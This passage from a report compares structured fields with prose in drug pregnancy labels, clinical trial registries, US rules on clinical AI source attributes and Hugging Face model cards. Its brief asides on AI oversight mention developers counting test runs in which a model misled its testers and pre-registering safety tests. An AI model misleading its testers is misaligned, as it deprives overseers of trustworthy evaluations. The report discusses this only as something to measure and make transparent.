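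Adding a heading doesn't produce the evidence to put under it, and evidence about drugs in pregnancy is hard to collect. Companies have historically left pregnant women out of drug trials, so most human data come from studies after approval. One speaker at the workshop said researchers need about 200 exposed pregnancies to rule out a doubling of birth defects overall, and about 2,000 to rule out a tripling of a rare defect, such as one that affects one pregnancy in a thousand. A registry for the asthma drug mepolizumab had a target of 200 exposed women and had found 23 after six years.

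The FDA identified 333 pregnancy studies of drugs already on the market. By July 2023 researchers had completed 65 of them, and 30 of those had led to a label change, on average 11 years after the study was first required. Most of the other 268 studies were still under way, so labels may still improve.

Advice written in prose also doesn't always follow from the evidence. Patel, Sushko and colleagues (2023), in *Availability of Safe and Effective Therapeutic Options to Pregnant and Lactating Individuals*, reviewed the latest labels of 422 drugs approved between 2001 and 2020. The main advice opposed use in pregnancy for 32 per cent of the drugs and supported it for less than 2 per cent. The advice was consistent with the human data for only four of the 46 drugs that had such data.

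### The case for a short code

Many clinicians regretted losing the letters or kept using them. In early 2018 the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology and the FDA surveyed allergists about the new format. In the first results, from 126 allergists, 62 per cent found the narrative unhelpful compared with the letter, and 29 per cent thought the sample label was concise. One complained that it was "a lot of reading" for a busy day in the clinic.

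AAAAI's *How are clinicians adapting to the removal of the pregnancy letter category* (2020) reports that 95 per cent of 184 allergists still used the letters to make prescribing decisions, and that less than half knew the FDA had replaced them. These respondents were only 12 per cent of those invited. They prescribed for an average of two pregnant women a month, so obstetricians might well answer differently.

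The letter had left out background risk and the risks of the disease, but in the first results 73 per cent of the same allergists found this information helpful. It could matter a great deal in asthma. Namazy cites a study in which more than a quarter of family doctors would have told pregnant patients with well-controlled asthma to reduce or stop their medicine. But after reading the sample label, 63 per cent of the allergists were unsure whether they would prescribe the drug. Their hesitation may be a reasonable response to weak evidence, but it could also leave some women without treatment they need.

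The psychiatrist Ruta Nonacs accepts that the letter system could mislead, but calls it "brilliant in its simplicity" in *Are Clinicians Using the PLLR to Guide Prescribing During Pregnancy?*, from the MGH Center for Women's Mental Health. A doctor could look up a letter while the patient was in the room. Most of the Australian community pharmacists interviewed for *Medications and pregnancy* also wanted to keep letter categories, alone or alongside a narrative.

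Researchers need categories too, so that they can count drugs by risk. In *Prescribed medicines among pregnant women attending health facilities in Eritrea*, researchers sorted drugs by the old letters and then by their own reading of the new narratives. The two methods agreed only moderately, and many category C drugs counted as "safe" under the second. The narratives evidently contained information that the letters had lost, but the researchers had to turn it back into categories before they could use it.

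FDA could have met some of these needs with a short code that had a separate field for each question. The letter's main fault was that it merged questions readers needed kept apart. One field might record whether there are adequate human studies, another what animal studies found, and a third whether pregnant women must avoid the drug. Software could read these fields, and together they would distinguish all three imaginary drugs. The size of the risk would probably have to stay in prose, because FDA's attempts to grade it went so badly.

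Ratings of AI risk could have the same fault, although this is an inference. For example, Anthropic's change of rating from "very low" to "low" combined the size of the risk with the company's uncertainty about it. If developers reported the estimated risk, the strength of the evidence and the release decision in separate entries, readers could see which had changed.

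## Clinical trial results: fields compared with journal prose

Much of the evidence on a drug label comes from clinical trials. Researchers have traditionally reported these trials in medical journals, where they decide which results go in a table and how to describe the rest. Under a 2007 US law, the sponsors of many trials must also enter their results in fixed tables on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry run by the National Library of Medicine (NLM). Because many trials appear in both formats, researchers can compare fields with prose more directly than they can for chemicals or drug labels.

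### What sponsors must post

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act covers trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices with a US connection, such as a study site in the country. It excludes phase 1 trials, which are mostly small first tests in people. The sponsor, usually a company or university, must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Results are due one year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome, according to the law firm King & Spalding's client note *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026). Sponsors can delay results by up to two years while they seek approval for the product, and can request a waiver in extraordinary circumstances.

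The results go into four kinds of table. These entries are for an invented trial of a blood pressure drug.

| Table | Drug group | Placebo group |
|---|---|---|
| Participant flow | 150 started, 128 finished | 150 started, 141 finished |
| Baseline data | Mean age 58 | Mean age 57 |
| Outcomes | Mean fall of 9 mmHg (standard deviation 8) | Mean fall of 4 mmHg (standard deviation 8) |
| Serious adverse events | 6 of 150 people | 1 of 150 people |

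An adverse event is any harm to a participant's health during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it. It is serious if, for example, the person dies or has to go to hospital. In a journal article, the researchers could sum up the last row by writing that the drug was "well tolerated". A reader could not compare that phrase with another drug's results, and would have trouble showing it was wrong. In the registry, the researchers have to enter a number for each group. They could still enter a false number, but it would be specific enough to disprove.

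### The same trials in both places

For *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2013), Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues took a random sample of 600 late-stage drug trials with results in the registry and searched for matching journal articles. Half of the trials had no article, so the registry may have been the only public source of their results. For 202 trials that had both, two reviewers recorded what each source contained. They counted a source as complete if it had the main figures needed to combine the trial with others.

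| Information | Complete in the registry | Complete in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Participant flow | 64% | 48% |
| Main result | 79% | 69% |
| Adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |

The gap was widest for serious adverse events. Complete reporting meant giving the number in each group, and more than a third of the articles did not do this. The article had more of this information than the registry in only one of the 202 trials.

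The articles reported some facts outside these four measures much more often than the registry records did. For example, 65 per cent of articles gave the number of people assessed for eligibility, compared with 1 per cent of registry records. This is probably because guidelines for journal articles call for this number and the registry's tables did not require it.

Required tables can also permit omissions. The law sets a default threshold of 5 per cent for reporting non-serious adverse events, and 174 of the 202 registry records covered only the most common ones. A non-serious side effect that affected one patient in 25 might therefore not appear. Riveros and colleagues note that earlier work criticised such thresholds, although a threshold does prevent the very long lists found on drug labels.

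This study is among the most direct evidence that fields improve completeness. Each pair of reports describes the same trial, so differences in how well trials were run can't explain the gap. But the registry and journals also differ in ways other than format. Sponsors of many of the trials had a legal duty to post, they had no page limit, and NLM staff checked their entries. The reviewers also knew which source they were reading. And because every trial in the sample already had posted results, the study doesn't cover sponsors who post none.

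Later comparisons also found that journal articles reported adverse events less fully than the registry did. *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Tang, Ravaud and colleagues, 2015) examined trials that had at least one serious adverse event in the registry. Of the 202 matching articles, 30 either did not mention serious adverse events or reported that there were none. In *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, all 99 registry records included adverse events, but only 21 of the 45 available articles reported them completely.

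The law may have improved the journal record too. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs that the FDA had approved. Before the law applied, 17 of 29 trials without a positive result were unpublished or published with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, this was true of 1 of 6. Six trials is a very small sample, and journals were also tightening their own registration rules in those years.

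A required field might have a similar effect on an AI developer who writes that a model "rarely" misled its testers, although this is an inference. The developer would have to enter the number of test runs and the number in which the model misled a tester. The second number would still depend on what the developer counted as misleading.

### Discrepancies and accuracy

Outside researchers usually can't see the patient data, so they look for errors by comparing sources. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared ClinicalTrials.gov records with journal articles for phase III trials, the large ones that companies run before seeking approval. The trials' main results had appeared in high-impact journals between January 2016 and June 2017, and 74 per cent of the trials had at least one discrepancy.

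Other teams found more or fewer discrepancies, depending on what they compared. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* reports consistent results for 67 per cent of trials. One of the others had its two groups swapped. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* covered trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The number of volunteers with adverse events differed in 62 per cent of comparisons, but the number with serious adverse events differed in only 9 per cent. Five serious events appeared in the registry but in none of the articles.

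A discrepancy between a registry entry and a journal article doesn't show which is wrong. The registry is usually more complete, but in five of the allergic rhinitis trials the two sources disagreed on how many patients had withdrawn because of adverse events, and the article had the higher number in four of those. Sometimes both are right, because the researchers counted over different periods. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* warns that people who write treatment guidelines may not know which source to treat as authoritative.

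*Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* cites a study that compared posted results with the FDA's own reports on newly approved drugs and found that they largely agreed. Copying errors are therefore less of a worry, at least for approved drugs. But the company supplies the data for both, so the two can agree and still both omit an event that a hospital never recorded. The comparisons between registry and journal therefore support the claim that fields make results more complete, but not that they make results more accurate.

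#### What the tables lose

The registry does not allow subjective narrative, so some information that journals provide is hard to find there. *The quality of reporting general safety parameters and immune-related adverse events* compared the two sources for 34 trials of a type of cancer drug. Every registry record stated that its side effects were coded in MedDRA, compared with ten of the articles. But every article named the scale the researchers used to grade severity, while only four registry records reported similar grades. Without those grades, a reader who learns that twelve patients had a rash may not be able to tell whether any of them needed treatment.

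Readers also have to work out for themselves what the numbers mean. Only half of the completed trials in *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* had an estimate of the treatment's effect or a test of statistical significance for the first main outcome. The results are even harder for patients to understand. An article in DIA Global Forum describes a check of 50 sets of posted results for information the public could use. All gave basic background about the study, but rarely in plain language. Sixty per cent explained how the drug might treat the condition, always in technical terms.

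### Outcome switching

The registry also holds a dated record of what researchers planned to measure. Suppose they register pain after six weeks as the main outcome and sleep as a secondary one. Pain does not improve but sleep does, so they write an article that presents sleep as the main outcome. If a trial measures enough things, one of them will probably improve by chance, and switching to it can make a failed trial look like a success. Readers can detect the switch by looking up the original registration, but not from the article alone.

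Estimates of how often published outcomes differ from registered ones vary widely. *Major discrepancies between what clinical trial registries record* found that in 11 of 20 trials in children, researchers had modified or downgraded a main outcome or promoted a secondary one. In the anaesthesiology comparison, under 3 per cent of articles failed to present the registered main outcome as the main one. The first study counted more kinds of change and had a tiny sample from one journal, so neither figure is a good estimate for medicine as a whole.

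Detecting a switch does not by itself get it corrected. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* reviewed 89 articles that looked for discrepancies, nearly all of them about medical research. In only one did the researchers try to correct what they found, by sending 58 letters to journal editors. A later trial tested whether giving peer reviewers information about the registration would reduce discrepancies in published articles, and found no effect.

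A dated record also can't show why a plan changed. Researchers sometimes have a good reason, such as a measuring device that turned out to be unreliable, and they need prose to explain it.

AI developers could register their tests in the same way, although this is an inference. Before testing a model, a developer would post the tests it planned to run and the score that would count as dangerous. Outsiders could then see whether it later dropped a test or changed the threshold. Zhu found that companies had changed safety frameworks without changing the version label, which suggests that someone other than the developer would have to date the registration.

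### Review before posting

Before a sponsor's tables appear on the registry, software checks the submission and then NLM staff read it. According to NLM's review criteria, the sponsor must correct or address the major issues that staff raise but may ignore the advisory ones.

Dobbins, Cox and colleagues, in *Characterizing Major Issues in ClinicalTrials.gov Results Submissions*, counted how often this happened over four weeks in 2015. Staff found major issues in 240 of 358 first submissions, or 67 per cent. A second reviewer then sorted the issues in 215 submissions:

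- 40 per cent had an invalid or inconsistent unit of measurement
- 26 per cent did not explain a scale well enough
- 24 per cent contradicted themselves
- 22 per cent included written results or conclusions
- 20 per cent had an unclear baseline or outcome measure

Software can check that the units field is filled in, but it may take a person to notice that "participants" is not a unit of blood pressure. A pain score of 7 is equally useless if the sponsor hasn't stated whether 10 is the best or worst possible score. Universities and other non-industry sponsors had more kinds of major issue per submission than companies did (2.5 against 1.9), perhaps because they have fewer staff who regularly prepare submissions.

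ECHA's staff sent back a much smaller share of chemical dossiers, but they were looking for different faults, so the comparison doesn't show that trial sponsors are more careless. Dobbins and colleagues all worked for ClinicalTrials.gov, and the second reviewer did not work independently of the first, so their figures are better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of exactly how often each occurs.

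NLM staff check only whether the entries are complete and make sense, and the sponsor remains responsible for the content. The review also takes time, and Clinical Leader (2016) reported that results took an average of 93 days to appear after submission, with a median of 55.

### Late and missing results

The registry's main failure is that many sponsors post results late or not at all. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) audited 4,209 trials with results due under the 2007 law. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41 per cent of the trials, and for 64 per cent by the time of the audit (HealthDay, 2020).

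In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6 per cent of the trials that the law very probably covers had no results in the registry. It had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. The percentage looks slightly better than DeVito's 36 per cent, but the FDA did not say what period it examined. Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* adds that some of the reminders seem to have gone to sponsors with a valid reason for delay or with results still in review. The FDA also counted trials as reported even if their results were years late.

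Even the results that sponsors post tend to appear slowly. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* found that the average time between the last data on a study's main outcome and the posting of its results stayed above one year from 2016 to 2023. Some of that delay may have been legal, because sponsors can postpone posting while they seek approval.

*Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials of a group of diabetes drugs. Of the 124 completed trials legally required to report results, 110 (89 per cent) had posted them, compared with 177 of the 687 others (26 per cent). The legal requirement probably explains at least part of this gap, but companies also report more often than other sponsors and may run more of the trials that the law covers.

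Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, think this may be true of a few, but that most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. They write for the companies that receive these letters, so they have a reason to be charitable. Whatever the cause, doctors have to choose drugs without the missing results.

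#### Penalties and public tracking

The law allows fines of up to 14,724 dollars per study per day, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. The FDA first sends a pre-notice asking the sponsor to comply voluntarily, and then a formal notice of noncompliance. It can impose a fine if the sponsor has not complied within 30 days of the formal notice.

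By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to Wicks and Clissold. In July the agency's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* still listed no fines. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). It had earlier written to Duchesnay about missing results from a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents, a group for which human data are especially scarce.

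FDA (2024) defended its approach in a reply to Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group that had asked for at least 250 pre-notices a year. The agency said that fines require evidence, witnesses and possibly a hearing, and that the staff who prepare them could be doing other safety work. It also said that no algorithm could reliably identify which trials the law covers, so staff have to read confidential documents. The registry has hundreds of thousands of machine-readable records, but the public therefore can't reliably use them to determine whether the law covers a given trial, which is the first thing an enforcer needs to know.

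Since 2018 a team at the University of Oxford has run a public website that names sponsors with overdue results. The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains that software infers from public fields whether the law covers a trial, then calculates the deadline from the completion date. A journal article does not count as reporting. The team can identify missing results because sponsors register trials in advance, so there is already a record to check. It could not detect a trial that nobody had registered or published.

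It is less clear that tracking has changed what sponsors do. DeVito and colleagues, who built the website, concluded in 2020 that compliance was "poor, and not improving". More recently, UAEM used the tracker's data to contact 39 sponsors with many overdue results. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that their compliance rose by an average of 2.17 per cent between December 2025 and March 2026, though some improved noticeably and others got worse. UAEM reported no comparison group, so the small rise may have had other causes.

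Letters from the regulator seem to work better. Acceleron ignored a letter about a trial with a negative result, then received the first formal notice in 2021. It posted the results within a day of the notice, according to RAPS's *Another drug firm faces potential fines*. By December 2023 the FDA had sent formal notices in five cases and resolved all of them without a fine.

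## Clinical AI in the United States: 31 required items, then repeal

Regulators have also tried a compulsory form for AI itself. Since January 2025, US vendors of certified health record software have had to show users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), introduced the requirement and, within a year of the deadline, proposed abolishing it. The repeal takes effect on December 28, 2026. The requirement will have lasted about two years, which is too short for a series of inspections like Europe's for safety data sheets, so the dispute has mostly been about whether anyone read the form.

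### What vendors had to show

ONC certifies the software that hospitals and doctors use for patient records. Vendors don't have to apply, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians use certified software, according to *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz.

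ONC (2024) added the 31 items, which it called source attributes, in a rule usually called HTI-1. The items applied to any tool that learns relationships from training data and uses them to predict, classify, recommend, evaluate or analyse. *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, points out that this definition did not depend on how risky the tool was. Software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment could therefore need the same 31 items as a sepsis alert.

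ONC arranged the items in nine groups. The entries in this table are for an invented sepsis alert.

| Group | Items | Entry for the alert | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Built and paid for by the record vendor; gives a risk score from 0 to 100 | Fact |
| Purpose | 4 | For nurses and doctors on adult wards; prompts an examination but does not order treatment | Fact |
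| Out-of-scope use | 2 | Not for children; may miss sepsis in patients whose medicines suppress fever | Judgement |
| Development and inputs | 4 | Trained on adult admissions to three university hospitals; uses age but not race; suitable for most large hospitals | Fact, except the last part |
| Fairness process | 2 | Vendor compared missed cases by sex and race, then retrained the model | Fact and judgement |
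| External validation process | 4 | A university tested the alert on records from two community hospitals | Fact |
| Performance figures | 5 | Caught 80% of cases in the vendor's data and 65% in the outside data; no study of deaths | Measurement |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | Vendor checks accuracy every three months; accuracy at this hospital not available | Fact and measurement |
| Update schedule | 2 | Retrained once a year; serious faults corrected within 60 days | Fact, if the vendor keeps to it |

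Most of the items were things the vendor knew or had decided, such as who paid for the tool and which patients it was for. Only six were direct requests for performance measurements. They covered accuracy and fairness (whether the tool works equally well for different groups) in three settings: data from the same source as the training data, data from elsewhere, and the hospital using the tool.

ONC did not prescribe a statistic for any of the six. One vendor could report the share of sepsis cases that its alert caught while another reported the share of its alerts that were correct, so a hospital could not compare the two. The entries also had to be in plain language. Vendors could display them directly or link to them, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association. The result was closer to free text under fixed headings than to a set of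 typed fields.

The judgements are harder to check than the measurements. A vendor has to decide which limitations are worth mentioning and whether its training data resemble the patients in a hospital it has never studied. Two vendors with the same evidence could reasonably give different answers.

Basic facts about a tool can reveal a serious flaw even without test results. In a letter opposing the repeal, the California Department of Justice (2026) described a tool that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The tool used high health costs as a sign of medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the tool underestimated how ill they were. If its developer had listed "predicted costs" as the output and "finding the patients with the greatest need" as the purpose, a careful reader might have spotted the mismatch.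 The developer could also have truthfully stated that race was not an input, which would have reassured many readers even though leaving race out had not made the tool fair.

### Blanks and tools from other suppliers

Vendors had to give complete and up-to-date descriptions of the tools they supplied as part of their own product. However, HTI-1 let them mark some items as unavailable, including the external validation process and the four of six performance measurements that covered outside data and the hospital's own patients. A vendor that had tested its sepsis alert only at the hospitals that provided its training data could therefore comply by reporting the results from those hospitals and marking these items as unavailable.

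Letting vendors answer "not available" was reasonable for a disclosure rule, because a buyer who sees that answer next to external validation learns something important about the product. But the form could not make the vendor do that validation, just as new headings on drug labels did not produce studies of pregnant women.

Many hospitals also connect other companies' tools to their record system. The record system's vendor did not have to describe these tools, but its software had to let users and other parties fill in the items themselves, as Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform* explains. ONC had proposed that the software should clearly indicate when another party's information was missing, but dropped this from the final rule, according to Healthcare IT News' *ONC inks final health IT certification rule*. A hospital could therefore have two sepsis tools in the same system, one with a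 full card and the other with an empty card and no warning.

Some users could also edit the entries. This made sense for the items on local performance, since a hospital may be the only organisation able to compare the alerts with what happened to its patients.

### Evidence on use and quality

ONC originally expected clinicians to ask for the information. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), published in the month of the deadline, suggested that they tell their managers and software vendors to "show me the source attributes!" The attributes were also meant to help organisations judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, according to *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* (2024) from AHIMA, an association of health information professionals.

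A year later, ONC wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no publicly available evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It also had no such evidence that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local patients.

These statements are weaker than they first appear. HTI-1 required vendors to show the attributes to users but not to publish them, so researchers had no public collection to audit as they did with drug labels and trial results. Any record of who opened a card would probably be in a vendor's or hospital's logs.

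Elsewhere in the same document, ONC did use vendors' records to support its proposal to drop a different requirement, on reconciling medication lists. It cited a report that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications. It gave no similar count for source attributes. The reports it cited covered 2024, before the cards were required, so reports for 2025 might have helped to settle the question.

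The more direct evidence came from the vendors' trade body, the EHR Association, which had told ONC in a letter that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with source attributes during care. This is plausible for a nurse with eight patients and a sepsis alert on the screen. But the vendors bore the cost of the cards, and the letter listed rules they wanted ONC to relax.

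Evidence from hospitals shows that they needed the information, but not that the cards met that need. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. Many relied on the vendor's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and reported that vendors withheld important details as proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether the change affected bias. The inquiry began more than two years before the deadline, so some hospitals may never have seen a card when they answered.

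Bonta also cited a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90 per cent of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important, but people who join a coalition on responsible AI were likely to say so, and not all respondents worked for hospitals. The use of CHAI's own model cards at 36 health systems is more informative, because federal rules did not require hospitals to adopt them.

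In a broader HHS consultation, the health sector similarly wanted help evaluating AI tools and governing their use, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026).

There is even less evidence on whether the entries were accurate. ONC based its case for repeal on use and benefit, and Bonta's letter was mainly about access to information. He did mention a 2024 settlement between the Texas Attorney General and a healthcare AI developer over false claims to providers about its products, and argued that inadequate or misleading cards should be improved, not abolished. But developers like that one would be writing the cards, so the settlement supports having someone else check them at least as strongly as it supports keeping them.

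### Why ONC repealed the requirement

ONC released its proposal on December 22, 2025, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). Part of the reason was political. The office had cited two executive orders in HTI-1, one on racial equity and one on AI safety, and President Trump revoked both in January 2025. A new order required agencies to review actions taken under the AI safety order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with its policy of promoting American dominance in AI. ONC noted that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before the AI safety order, but acknowledged that it had shared many of that order's aims.

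It also gave four practical reasons. The first was that clinicians lacked the time and training to use the information.

The second was that the expected benefits had not appeared. In 2024 ONC had estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to 3 billion dollars over ten years. By December 2025 it understood that the benefits were "not being realized". The cards had then been compulsory for less than a year, and a hospital that already had a sepsis tool might not have been due to choose another. The estimate may well have been too optimistic, but December 2025 was very early to test it.

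The third reason was uneven treatment. The EHR Association called it "simply unacceptable" that certified vendors faced strict requirements while many other technology companies selling health AI did not. ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal authority to treat similar products alike. Finally, vendors had told ONC that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation.

The final rule, usually called HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. It cut 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). Although ONC cut fewer criteria than the 34 it had proposed, it still removed the source attributes and a related duty on vendors to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28 and takes effect on December 28, except for three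 provisions that start on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

ONC's final reasons for the repeal included that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC also considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argued that lower barriers to certification would bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice.

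HHS estimates that the rule will save 1.55 billion dollars. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), this is the present value of saving 108.1 million dollars a year indefinitely. The estimate covers the whole rule, not just the cards, so it can't be used to judge whether 31 items per tool were expensive compared with what a hospital might learn from them.

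The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule and was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. The association did not mention source attributes in its statement.

### The objections

Bonta answered each of ONC's reasons. If providers found the cards hard to use, he wrote, ONC should revisit them and make them more useful. ONC had proposed a similar compromise for a neighbouring requirement. Vendors complained that they had to support predictive tools that used any item in a national data standard, even a patient's phone number, so ONC proposed to shorten the list of data items, but it did not propose to shorten the list of source attributes.

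He was also unpersuaded by the argument that ONC should drop the cards because other companies did not have to provide them. Nearly all hospitals use certified software, so a requirement on certified vendors reaches most of the market even if it misses some competitors. His reasoning is persuasive for tools that come with the record system, but less so for tools that hospitals buy elsewhere, for which HTI-1 guaranteed little more than a place to enter the information.

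His most specific argument concerned a legal duty on hospitals. Under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, providers must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability. The source attributes included this information. Without the cards, a hospital still has the duty but must get the information from the vendor some other way.

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments on the source attributes opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that the real readers had always been a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, not clinicians on a ward. These teams could ask for the card before a tool went live and later compare the vendor's description with what the tool did. Nonalgorithmic also says that many decision tools in health records fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves the discrimination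 rule as the only federal check on them.

### What low use at the bedside shows

Suppose that before a hospital buys the invented sepsis alert, a committee of six reads its card, notices that accuracy fell from 80 to 65 per cent on outside data, and insists on a local trial. The alert is later shown to 600 nurses and doctors, none of whom opens the card. Judged by the share of users who opened it, the card failed almost completely, but it affected the care of every patient the alert covered.

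Low use by clinicians is therefore good evidence against showing them 31 items, and it counts against ONC's own advice of December 2024. A nurse deciding whether to call a doctor needs to know what the alert means for this patient, not who funded the model. Low use is poor evidence about committees, which might read a card once and never return to it.

The objectors' evidence is also incomplete. They showed that hospitals wanted to know more about the tools they buy, and it is plausible that committees would read the cards, but they did not show that committees had read them or that a card had changed a purchase. Bonta's interviews and CHAI's survey measured demand, and people often ask for documents that they later ignore. It remains unclear whether the cards were useful to the readers who mattered most, and ONC removed the requirement before anyone had a good answer.

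Better evidence would not have been difficult to collect. ONC could have asked a sample of hospitals whether their committees had received the cards, which entries they had used, and whether they had rejected or restricted a tool as a result. Vendors could have counted separately how often administrators and clinicians opened the cards. The lesson for other AI documentation, inferred from this one case, is to name the intended readers before a form becomes compulsory and to decide how to find out whether they use it.

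Some hospitals will probably keep asking for the information. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they write the 31 items into their contracts and require new entries with every model update. A large hospital group may have the bargaining power to get these terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. ONC expected vendors to keep some of the other functions it proposed to deregulate, such as the list of a patient's implanted devices, because customers already relied on them. It had no such reason to expect vendors to keep the cards, because it had just argued that nobody used them.

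The essay also advises hospitals to record how often staff override an alert or reverse a tool's output. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. This gap emerged from the tool's actual use, so a vendor could not have put it on a card before the pilot began. It doesn't show that the AI was wrong each time, because a cautious system might be designed to leave doubtful cases to people.

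## Model cards on public repositories: what developers fill in by choice

ONC's 31 items were compulsory for certified vendors, and the EU has a mandatory form for general-purpose models. Most other AI documentation is voluntary, including the largest public collection, the model cards on Hugging Face. Anyone can upload a model there for others to download, adapt and upload again. According to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, developers should include a card but don't have to. Because the cards are public, researchers can count what developers choose to write.

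### Data on top, prose below

A Hugging Face card is a single text file. It opens with a block of metadata that software can read, and the rest is free text. The block for camembert-base, a French language model, includes these lines:

```
language: fr
license: mit
datasets:
- oscar
```

The developers trained the model on the OSCAR dataset and released it under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains how the site uses dataset and licence entries like these.

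| Entry | What the site does with it |
|---|---|
| Licence | Shows it on the model's page and lets visitors filter by it |
| Language | Lets visitors filter by it |
| Datasets | Links to the datasets and lets visitors filter by them |
| Base model | Links to the model that the developer adapted, and lists other models adapted from it |
| Task, such as text generation | Lets visitors filter by it and picks a suitable box for trying out the model |
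| Evaluation results | Shows the scores on the model's page |

Hugging Face indexes the full text of every card, so visitors can also search the prose. They can find cards that contain the word "bias", but they can't filter for models whose developers tested for bias.

Many of the entries take little effort. Software libraries often add metadata when a developer uploads a model. For models built with the site's most common library, Hugging Face determines the task from a configuration file. The site's editing form offers a menu of common licences and accepts only valid tasks. The form does not check test scores in the same way, and *Evaluate on the Hub* notes that the scores in a card often come from the model's own author.

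One metadata entry, the tag "not-for-all-audiences", concerns harm. If a developer adds it, visitors have to click through a warning before they see the card. Limitations, biases and unsuitable uses belong in the free text.

### How much developers write

The first large count, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It examined the site in October 2022, when it had about 75,000 models and fewer than half had a card. A keyword search of 32,111 cards found sections on training in 74 per cent, limitations in 17 per cent, evaluation in 15 per cent and environmental impact in 2 per cent. The cards of the 100 most downloaded models were better, with limitations sections in 39 per cent.

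Cards have since become more common. On December 22, 2025, the site had 2.3 million models, and about two-thirds had a card (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026, *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*). But there is little sign that developers now write more about risk. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, searched 461,181 cards from July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, and found one in only 14 per cent. The earlier figure of 17 per cent came from a different search method, so the difference doesn't show a decline.

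Some cards contain almost no information. Bajcsy and Keyrouz counted the words in all 1.6 million card files, excluding common ones such as "the", and the two most frequent were "information" and "needed". This is probably because Hugging Face's template uses "More Information Needed" as a placeholder, and many developers upload it unchanged. A program that looks only for headings could count such a card as having a section on bias.

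Popular models give a more favourable picture. In April 2025, *AI Model Cards* by Mehraj, Cao and colleagues examined 90 cards for popular or trending models: 50 from Hugging Face, 20 from Kaggle, and 10 each from Nvidia's and Google's catalogues.

| Subject | Cards that covered it, out of 90 |
|---|---|
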